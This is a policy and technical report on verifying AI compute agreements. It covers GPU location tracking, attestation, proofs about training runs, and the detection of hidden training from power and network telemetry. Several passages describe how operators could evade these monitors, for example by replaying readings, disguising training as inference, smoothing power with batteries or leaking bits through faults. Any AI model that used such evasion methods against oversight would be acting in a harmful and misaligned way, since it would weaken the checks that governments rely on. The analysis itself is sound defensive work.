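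Attestation would improve on an ordinary inspection because a replica server has no certified device key and could not produce a valid signature. In a case filed in March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The prosecutors said that an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks.

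In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options and found timed signals the cheapest, according to Infobae, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The article also described them as the hardest option to evade. The cost finding is plausible, because a server can repeat a check automatically, whereas each inspection takes staff and travel. But a smuggler's cost of evading the check depends more on how hard it is to extract device keys than on what the check costs the verifier.

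The commercial objection is that the checks could drive customers away even if they work. The Townhall column, written by someone who voted as a congressman for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, compares the bill to that law. It argues that the law led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. The writer fears that buyers will likewise turn to Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked NVIDIA whether location features could serve as back doors. A technical explanation of why they could not may fail to reassure a customer who distrusts the US government. But the Action Fund argues that without tracking, the government would have to restrict sales to whole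 regions, which would also drive customers away.

By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the Act and two other bills on chip exports in the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said the bills had changed little. At that point the leaders had not published the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

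### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the bill, NVIDIA built a tool that does much of what the bill would require. It introduced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and at first made it optional. Customers would install it themselves, and it would estimate the GPUs' location using their confidential-computing functions and the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, observed that the tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

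In that form, the tool met the standard NVIDIA had set in its August 2025 post against kill switches, where it accepted software that was optional and under the user's control. The company then made the tool harder to refuse. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it made the tool compulsory for some foreign "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialise in AI computing. NVIDIA also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery and said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, CBS News reports.

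These companies must now use the tool, but they still have some control over it because they install it themselves and can read its source code. The tool can't disable a GPU or change how it runs, which is consistent with NVIDIA's position on kill switches. NVIDIA can require the tool because it chooses its customers, not because of anything in the chip. A neocloud that refused would keep its working GPUs but might struggle to buy more. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

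A Commerce Department auditor can rely more on the results from newer chips. The program runs on a computer that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could alter it to send false readings. TecnoAndroid reports that on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the tool also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine and correctly configured. The tool works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without that check, even though the H100 supports attestation for confidential computing. For those chips, the auditor largely has to trust the customer. NVIDIA has not specified how auditors will verify location.

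Customers have to trust NVIDIA with more than a location, because the tool also sends NVIDIA's cloud service data on power use, how busy each GPU is, and traffic between chips. These readings do not include the customer's models or data, but they could show when a company was training a large model. A landmark server needs only a signature and a delay to check location. Tom's Hardware notes that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, but a break-in at the cloud service could still expose the activity of many data centres at once.

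The requirement also misses the usual smugglers. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor typically imports the GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. A company that intends to vanish will not install tracking software, so NVIDIA or the Commerce Department could notice its missing chips only by comparing the enrolled GPUs with a list of all those sold. Huizenga's amendment would allow the department to keep that kind of record.

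## Proving facts about a workload without revealing its content

Device attestation shows which firmware a chip started with, but not what the chip computed afterwards. Workload attestation would prove facts about the computation, such as its size, without revealing the model, data or training methods.

### What a developer might have to prove

Firmware is easy to check because it is one fixed file, and the manufacturer publishes its correct fingerprint. No one could publish a training run's fingerprint in advance. The run may last months on thousands of chips, each handling only a small part of the work, and its inputs are trade secrets.

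A developer might have to prove how much computation a run used. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each chip count its clock cycles, or some other measure of activity, and sign the total with its own key. One chip's count does not show which model the work was for. The verifier therefore has to add up the counts from every chip that contributed, and the developer could leave some out.

Claims about data can be harder to prove. A developer needs only one example to show that the training data included a particular book, but to show that the data contained nothing about building weapons, somebody has to check all of it with a program that recognises such material. For a claim about safety evaluations, the developer has to show that it tested the same model it trained and did not prepare the model for the test questions.

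The hardest claim to prove is that no training took place, because the developer has to account for everything its chips did. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a shortcut, in which a data centre would prove that its work was compartmentalized without revealing the work. The paper argues that inference (running a finished model) naturally has this property and that training a frontier model cannot have it. This is plausible because a chatbot can answer each user separately, whereas a training run has to keep combining results from all its chips.

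### Reports from inside a trusted execution environment

One method is to run a checking program in a trusted execution environment:

1. The developer and the verifier inspect the program's source code and agree on it.
2. The developer loads the model and data into the protected area in encrypted form.
3. The hardware measures the program, as it would measure firmware.
4. The program examines the data or tests the model, and produces an answer.
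5. The verifier receives the answer and the program's fingerprint, both signed by a key in the hardware.

The verifier learns that the agreed program gave that answer, but never receives the model or the data. The verifier can also load test questions that the developer will not see. The nonprofit OpenMined has demonstrated this kind of mutual code inspection with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, according to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

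This method is fast because ordinary processors do the work at close to their usual speed. However, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that users have to trust the hardware vendor and how it built the protected area. The developer also has physical access to the hardware, so it might be able to forge an answer with the same inexpensive attacks that threaten device attestation.

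The method is better suited to a test of a finished model on one server than to a training run. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to extend it to large numbers of GPUs, and how to verify a dataset when only some of the GPUs handle the input. A developer could also run the work it was willing to report inside the protected area and do the rest elsewhere.

### Re-running parts of a training transcript

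A developer can instead keep a detailed record of the run, called a training transcript, and let a verifier repeat parts of it. The transcript contains the code, the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals. The check has five steps:

1. During training, the developer sends the verifier a hash of each part of the transcript. This is a commitment, because the developer cannot change the part later without changing its hash.
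2. After the run, the verifier chooses some segments at random. A segment is the training between two checkpoints.
3. The developer supplies the data, code and checkpoints for those segments to a computer that the verifier trusts.
4. The computer confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier learns whether each segment passed.

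In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud named the underlying problem "proof of training data". A convincing transcript needs two properties, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls faithfulness and uniqueness. It is faithful if the declared work produces the declared weights, and unique if nobody could feasibly write a faithful transcript without doing that work. A verifier can test faithfulness by re-running the work. One test of uniqueness, from Choi and colleagues, looks for traces in a checkpoint of the data used just before it, since a language model briefly retains its most recent training data unusually well.

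The verifier does not have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a run's segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The chance is nearly the same whether those 300 are 1% of a run with 30,000 segments or 0.01% of a run with 3 million.

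Re-running even 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would keep 10,000 H100s busy for about three days. Shorter segments would reduce this computation but require more checkpoints. One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 30,000 of them would fill 24 petabytes, before counting the other data that a re-run needs.

The 95% figure assumes that the developer committed to the whole transcript before learning which segments the verifier would choose, and that a re-run reliably separates true segments from false ones. GPUs often add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. A verifier who tolerates small differences could also accept some false segments. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making the GPUs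 repeat their calculations exactly slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%. For some ways of dividing a model among chips, the slowdown is still much larger.

The assumption that 1% of segments are false can fail, because a developer could secretly train a model on other chips and insert its weights at one point in the transcript. Only the segment with that sudden change would fail a re-run, and randomly re-running 300 of 30,000 segments would find it 1% of the time. The verifier can also re-run the segments where the weights changed most. To avoid that check, the developer would have to spread the change over many segments, which would make random checks more likely to catch it.

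Sampling also tests only the work that the developer declared, so a developer who trained a second, undeclared model could pass every check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, or a hash of one, preferably signed by the chip. The developer would need a transcript that explained every snapshot. The paper estimates that this method could be ready in one to five years, but it would not cover chips the verifier doesn't know about. To find those, the verifier would need other evidence, such as power use and network signals.

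### A working prototype

In April 2026, Ansari classed cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes. Five months later, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) described a system that records and re-runs training. The system worked on models with up to 2 billion parameters, slowed training by at most 19%, and used at most 11% more memory.

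The system fingerprints the weights after every update by multiplying them by a fixed set of numbers and hashing the much smaller result, which is faster than hashing the weights themselves. A checking program on the developer's computers re-runs about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and adds the results to a signed record. The verifier only has to read this record, so it needs far less computing power than the developer.

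Each false update has a 1% chance of being checked. A developer who falsified 300 updates would be caught about 95% of the time, but one who falsified ten only about 10%. In the experiments, the system almost always detected substituted data in the amounts known attacks need to corrupt a model.

Liu and Sharma built the system mainly to make research easier to trust, and its central assumption may not hold between rival states. The checking program hides its signing keys in deliberately obscure code, and the researchers assume that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour or alter the program unnoticed. But the developer controls the computer that runs the program and can study the code indefinitely. A slower version could use zero-knowledge proofs instead of obscure code.

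### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer commits to the weights and data, expresses the computation as a very large set of equations, and records every intermediate value. It then uses those values to build a short proof that all the equations hold. The verifier can check the proof in seconds or less, without seeing the values.

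Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck makes these quick to verify. It checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the developer must give an answer consistent with the previous one. A developer that began with a false total cannot predict the random numbers, so it will almost certainly contradict itself.

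Producing the proof takes far longer than checking it. Xia and colleagues and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the following results, which are only roughly comparable because the hardware and settings varied:

| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One training step of an image-recognition model | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step of a language model | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
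| One pass of a 2,048-token text through a language model | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| A language model's score on a 512-token text (main operations only) | 13 billion | 2 minutes |

The fine-tuning result covers a low-compute method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, yet the proof took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster time, 17 to 31 seconds a step, but Xia and colleagues list no model size for it. They also cite a vendor's claim, made in a blog post, that a system called Attestable can prove 53 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That claim has not been peer reviewed and concerns only inference.

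Proofs are slow partly because they need different arithmetic. AI chips are fastest with 8- or 16-bit numbers, but proofs use exact integers of 31 to 256 bits. The developer must also commit to every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the GPU allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on one chip only because the program handles the model's layers one at a time.

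If proving a training run takes 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving every step of a 60-day run would take the same chips about 164 years. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a method based on re-running computations, also describes current proof systems as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models. Proving a random sample of steps would help, since one GPU could prove 300 steps in 20 hours at four minutes each. But nobody has produced such proofs for the full training of a large language model, in which every weight changes.

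Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to verify facts about a training run without revealing its content. During training, the developer would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, while an auditor's device recorded hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor would later challenge random parts of the run, and the developer would repeat them and prove that the results matched both sets of hashes. If 1% of all the values were wrong, a check of 4,605 chosen at random would fail to detect the error only once in 10^20 attempts.

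The proofs could also show that a running total of FLOP stays below a declared limit, or that a run had no reinforcement-learning phase. The researchers estimate that the scheme, which nobody has built, would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a proof of concept suitable for deployment would take about 36 months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times.

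They think the riskiest step is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million parameters. That seems wrong, because Liang and colleagues list a 2024 system, Kaizen, that did so for a model with 10 million (the image-recognition result in the table). A 405-billion-parameter model is still about 40,000 times larger.

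Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how a finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The auditor chooses what to measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then reveals the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the work it requires does not depend on the length of the training run, but the proof also does not show how much computation or what data the developer used. The researchers timed the main operations separately on synthetic inputs and added up the results, but did not time a complete audit.

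### A jointly trusted facility

Two parties could also build a facility they both trust, where computers examine secret data and release only a yes or no. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a version in which the developer gives its whole training transcript to a mutually trusted data centre, which re-runs parts of it and can check almost anything about the run, including the model's architecture and data. The re-run is ordinary training on ordinary chips, so it avoids the enormous amount of computation that zero-knowledge proofs require.

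It also puts the developer's most valuable secrets in a building that the developer does not fully control. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposes keeping the data at the developer's own site. His design, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has five steps:

1. Simple devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves the AI servers. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the developer keeps the original data.
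2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and sends them to an isolated room in the data centre over a one-way link.
3. The developer supplies the matching data to two computers in the room, one that it trusts and one that the verifier trusts.
4. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the work and applies the agreed tests.
5. If the computers agree, the result leaves the room by a route that both sides can monitor.

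*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) develops the hashing method. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but both have to inspect the optical parts that copy signals or force them to travel one way, and guards or sensors have to watch the site. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

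A missing or altered file would count as a failed check. A re-run that gives the wrong result is harder to interpret, because the cause might be cheating, a software error or a faulty chip. If every wrong result counted as a violation, the agreement could quickly collapse, but if wrong results were easy to excuse, a party could pass off cheating as an error. Cankaya leaves the parties to agree on a procedure for investigating wrong results.

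### What the answers reveal

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved, but the statement itself can reveal a good deal. In Liang and colleagues' method, the auditor knows the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier's instructions contain it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the procedure private but accept that outsiders could still work out the model's number of layers and approximate size.

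Timing can also reveal a model's size. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A developer can prevent this leak by always taking the same time to answer. A commitment can also reveal a short file, because anyone who guesses the file's contents can hash the guess and compare the result with the commitment. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

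An auditor's questions can also reveal the auditor's own secrets. Under Liang and colleagues' method, the developer sees the test text, so an auditor who wanted to know whether a model could explain a classified weapon design would have to disclose part of the design. Running the test in a trusted execution environment, or in a room both sides trust, could protect the secrets of both.

Even if every proof is perfect, the answers to many narrow questions can together reveal content. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities. A small secret can therefore be found quickly. A verifier who knew only that a run had used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP could find the total to within 1% with ten questions, by halving the range on a logarithmic scale each time. Model weights are much harder to extract this way. A 13-billion-parameter model stored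 at 16 bits per parameter contains 208 billion bits, and learning them all at 1,000 questions a day would take about 570,000 years.

A verifier can extract secrets from the training data more easily if it can ask about fragments. If the data contains a known phrase followed by a secret 16-digit number, guessing the whole number could take 10^16 questions. But if the verifier can ask whether the phrase followed by a 1 appears in the data, then the phrase followed by a 2, and so on, it can find the number one digit at a time with at most 160 questions.

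Some existing designs allow questions of this kind. Liu and Sharma's certificate lets any verifier check whether a fragment of text was in the training data. If the certificate is public and very short fragments are allowed, nobody can limit the number of guesses. ZkAudit, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, lets auditors request any function of the data and model the developer has committed to. Such a function could copy out a page of the data. Liang and colleagues let the auditor measure how predictable a chosen text is to a model. This score can suggest whether the text was in the training data, and a number can reveal more than a yes or no. They consider an auditor who tries to extract secrets from the proof, but their guarantee does not cover what an auditor could infer from the answers to well-chosen questions.

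The remedy is to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number. If a treaty allowed five yes-or-no questions about each of 100 training runs, the answers would contain at most 500 bits, about as much as a short sentence. The developer also has to take part in every proof, so it can see each question and refuse an improper one, which owners of Clipper devices could not do. But a refusal might look like an admission of guilt, so the rules would have to specify which questions a developer may refuse.

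A dishonest verifier might also leak data through deliberate errors. In Cankaya's design, no result leaves the room if the two computers disagree, so the verifier's computer could signal one bit by giving a wrong answer. Cankaya would therefore limit the number of faults. The limit has to be strict, because the timing of a fault also carries information. The position of one fault among 1,000 audits can encode any number from 1 to 1,000, or about ten bits, so 26 such faults could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Wiping the computer's memory between audits would prevent it from leaking a key piece by piece.

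### Who can read the content

The Lawfare article argues that the United States and China could use a program instead of human inspectors to verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. Inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can examine a program line by line and confirm that it keeps only the agreed answer. On this view, the verifier never gains access to the content, so the analogy with key escrow fails.

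Cankaya doubts that rivals could rely on this if the program runs on a chip that one of them made. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Inspecting the source code would not reveal it. Cankaya therefore advises against trying to build general-purpose processors that both countries would trust.

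The Lawfare view fits zero-knowledge proofs best, because only the developer's own computers handle the secret data. The verifier relies on mathematics and correct software for the proof, but needs independent evidence that the proof describes work on real chips, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a device to the network.

A trusted execution environment leaves the content readable inside the chip, and its secrecy depends on the hardware maker. A Chinese developer would have reason to fear that an American maker had left a hidden way to read the data. In Cankaya's room, the verifier's computer reads the developer's data directly. The walls, guards and one-way links have to stop that computer from sending the data out.

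None of these methods needs a stored key that could decrypt old data, and none has to work within the two hours that police wanted for key recovery. The closest parallel with escrow is a shared data centre that keeps several developers' transcripts, because a single break-in could expose all their models and data. In Cankaya's version, a compromised computer could read only the samples one developer had supplied to that room.

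## Detecting large training runs from power and network signals

A large training run needs thousands of chips, draws a lot of power for weeks or months, and sends regular bursts of traffic between the chips. A verifier can measure all of this from outside, even if the developer never declares the run. The measuring equipment contains no key that could stop a chip or decrypt its data, so an attacker who took over the equipment could spy on a data centre but not shut it down. The equipment also works with chips sold before anyone proposed adding controls.

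### The size of a large run

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip, the rate in the licence example, a run that reached the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. The per-chip figure is reasonable, because *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers, which normally hold eight chips, peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, or 1.05 kilowatts per chip before cooling.

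A developer who spread the same run over a year would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Lower compute thresholds are also harder to monitor. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 90-day run of that size draws about 4.5 megawatts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that power can also be used to rule a site out. A site with a 5-megawatt supply could run about 3,600 of these chips, which would need more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP. An inspector would have to check the site for hidden generators. Ansari mentions infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared data centres by their heat.

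*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that, hour by hour, a training run's power use resembles a large factory's, with thousands of chips running near full power for days or months. When a large share of the chips go idle, power can fall to 20–25% of the maximum within seconds and recover just as fast. Power also rises and falls about once a second, because in each training step the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power.

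Inference lacks this rhythm because requests arrive at different times. It can still produce sudden rises in power use, for example when millions of people open the same AI assistant at the start of the working day, as *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out.

### Where the sensor sits

A sensor closer to the chips gives more detail, which helps the verifier but also exposes more of the developer's business.

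| Sensor | What it can show | What else it may expose | How an operator could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's electricity meter | Size of the site, and the rhythm of training if it takes readings fast enough | When the site is busy | Batteries or private generators |
| Cloud provider's records | Customer, chip type, hours used | Customers' identities and budgets | Renting from several providers |
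| Network tap between servers | Which chips work together, and when | How the developer divides the model among chips | Extra traffic or unmonitored cables |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Training or inference on that chip | Possibly the model's architecture | Disguised workloads |
| Counters on the chip | Power, temperature, memory use | When and how hard each chip works | False readings from altered software |

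Cloud providers already keep most of these records for billing and maintenance. At the rate above, 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, so a provider could warn a regulator when a customer reached a set fraction of that, without looking at the customer's code or data. But the provider's records don't cover chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

A limit on cluster size does not replace a count of chip-hours. The executive order also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of 32,000 H100s can perform only about a third that many 16-bit operations a second, yet in 90 days it could complete a training run large enough to require a report.

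Taps on the links between individual chips would be very difficult to install, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, compared with terabytes between chips, and have more open specifications, but a tap there would miss what happens inside each server.

### Telling training from inference

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) trained on 1,404 runs across nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Once a second, it read nine values that the chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. It labelled 98.2% of 30-second samples correctly, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

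The researchers then invented 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. It usually did well against unfamiliar ones, but it caught only 43–87% of those designed with knowledge of its inner workings. In one attack, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises spread over several GPUs, although the largest machine had only eight GPUs.

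These results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. An operator who controls the software could replay old readings from an inference job, so the chip would have to protect its counters and sign their values. Detection would then depend on device keys and trusted firmware, as remote attestation does.

A verifier's own probe avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dips when it updates the model's weights.

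Four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28–69%. The most successful method mixed inference with updates to a small set of added weights, and the classifier detected it 48–88% of the time. A rule based on the brief dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%. But a verifier would need a probe on every chip it wanted to check, physical access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

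A single meter for the whole building would be far easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method for one:

1. Split the power readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest fluctuations, with a penalty for jumps in frequency.
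4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score is above a threshold.

The path matters because a training run's rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency fails. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings and falsely flagged 1% of samples with no training run. This evidence is weaker than that from the single-chip studies because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre and relied on their own model of inference.

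They also simulated eight ways for an operator to hide a run. Most failed, including mixing training with other work until training was only a fifth of the load. The most effective was to vary how much data the chips process before each exchange. This hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the detection method still caught 87% of these runs over a full day of readings. Varying the data doesn't slow the chips, but it makes learning less efficient. In a test on a very small language model, the operator needed 93% more computation to get the same result. If that held for a 10^26 FLOP run, 32,000 chips would need about 174 days instead of 90.

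The study did not simulate large batteries, which may be a better disguise. A battery that charged while the chips communicated and discharged while they computed could make the building's power draw look steady. If power fell by 30% once a second, the 45-megawatt site would need equipment that could handle about 10 megawatts, but it would need to store only about a kilowatt-hour. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. That is harder if the storage is inside the racks, as in NVIDIA's GB300 systems. Their power supplies smooth these swings to protect the grid, so an honest site may look much like one that is hiding a training run.

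### Energy use is a poor measure of computation

Even a meter that detects training may not show whether the run crossed a FLOP threshold, because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much secret work an operator could add to declared work before total energy use looked suspicious. On A100 chips, one operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. Even among 16-bit operations, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

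An operator could do the declared work at the low end of this range and spend the saved energy on secret 8-bit operations, at as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Let h be the fraction of the machine's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. The secret work, measured against the same capacity, cannot exceed either limit:

energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 2.14 is the range in energy use, 2.19 − 1.10, divided by 0.51. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about idle power, and the 2 in the time limit reflects the chip doing 8-bit operations twice as fast. When the declared work uses 42% of capacity, both limits are about 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out that the machine secretly performed more operations than it could have performed openly in the whole period.

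This limit is a worst case that a real schedule may not reach. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity. With additional checks, such as re-running the declared work under the conditions the verifier observed, they reduced the limit to 5.9%. A power meter can therefore help check a declared total, but it cannot replace the other checks.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when secret runs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clusters are secretly training large models, and that a test correctly flags 95% of them and correctly clears 95% of the others. It flags 9.5 guilty clusters on average and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 innocent ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

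9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

The 95% is realistic. Ansari cites that accuracy for classifiers that recognised AI training in records from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system whose users were not trying to hide anything. The same sum gives very different results for other tests:

| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate both ways, 1,000 clusters | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
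| Same test, only the 100 largest clusters | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, 1,000 clusters | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test, disguised runs, 1,000 clusters | 8.7 | 1.0 | 90% |

The second row assumes that all ten secret runs are in the 100 largest clusters. Counting chips and checking power supplies can therefore help more than improving the classifier, because they rule out sites without secret runs before the test begins.

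The last row shows the value of repeated measurement. If 1% of five-minute samples triggered false alarms, each innocent site would have about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the samples into a running score, and raise an alarm only when the chance of innocent work producing such a score is below about 1 in 1,000.

Repeating the test does not help with an innocent workload that always resembles training. Servers that process large batches of prompts can have a similar cycle and might set off the alarm every day. A verifier could list the frequencies of known look-alikes at each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for instrument noise, but an operator who knew the list could train at one of those frequencies. An alarm therefore justifies asking questions or inspecting the site, but not imposing a penalty.

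### Spread-out runs and reinforcement learning

Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Low-communication training already makes this plausible. In that case, verifiers would have to check small data centres as well as large ones. If a developer divided 32,000 chips among 20 sites, each site would have 1,600 chips and draw about 2.3 megawatts.

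The chips at each site would still compute and communicate in step, so the one-second rhythm would remain. The larger difficulty is the number of innocent sites. If the 20 sites in the run were among 20,000 of similar size, a test that correctly classified 95% of each group would flag 19 of the 20 and 999 innocent sites, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be true. But the verifier would need to confirm only one of the 19 to expose the run, and could then look for other sites that had exchanged data with that one.

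Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because most of its computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. A developer can run this step on one group of machines and update the model on another. A classifier would be correct to label the first group "inference", but the verifier would then miss most of the run.

Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is Rahman and Tajdari's mix of training with 2 to 20 times as much inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught 52–60% of the training disguised as inference, and one trained on other disguises caught 87–100%. Those tests ran training and inference on the same GPUs, so they provide little evidence about cases where the two run on separate machines.

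In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts need regular copies of the updated weights, and a network tap might reveal those transfers. Regulators could also count the inference used to generate attempts towards the training threshold, but they would then need to distinguish it from inference for customers, which a power meter cannot do.

### What traffic records reveal

Network taps need not record the content of messages. Many data centres already keep flow records, which list only the sender, receiver, time, size and duration of each transfer. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used such records to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform where customers normally keep the details of their jobs secret, even from the operator.

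From one minute of records, the system sorted 2,880 GPUs into 19 separate training jobs, since GPUs in different jobs do not exchange data. It then identified how the developer had divided each job among its GPUs. GPUs that hold successive layers of a model send each other messages of a consistent size, while GPUs that hold copies of the same layers exchange large, varied bursts at the end of each step. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the system classified every connection correctly. In another test, it reconstructed the timing of training with less than 0.3% error.

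A competitor could use these flow records to learn how many copies of a model a developer was training and how quickly each step ran. The size of the traffic bursts would probably also roughly indicate the number of parameters. Encrypting the traffic between chips, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest for fixed sets, would not hide this information, because flow records can be collected without reading the messages.

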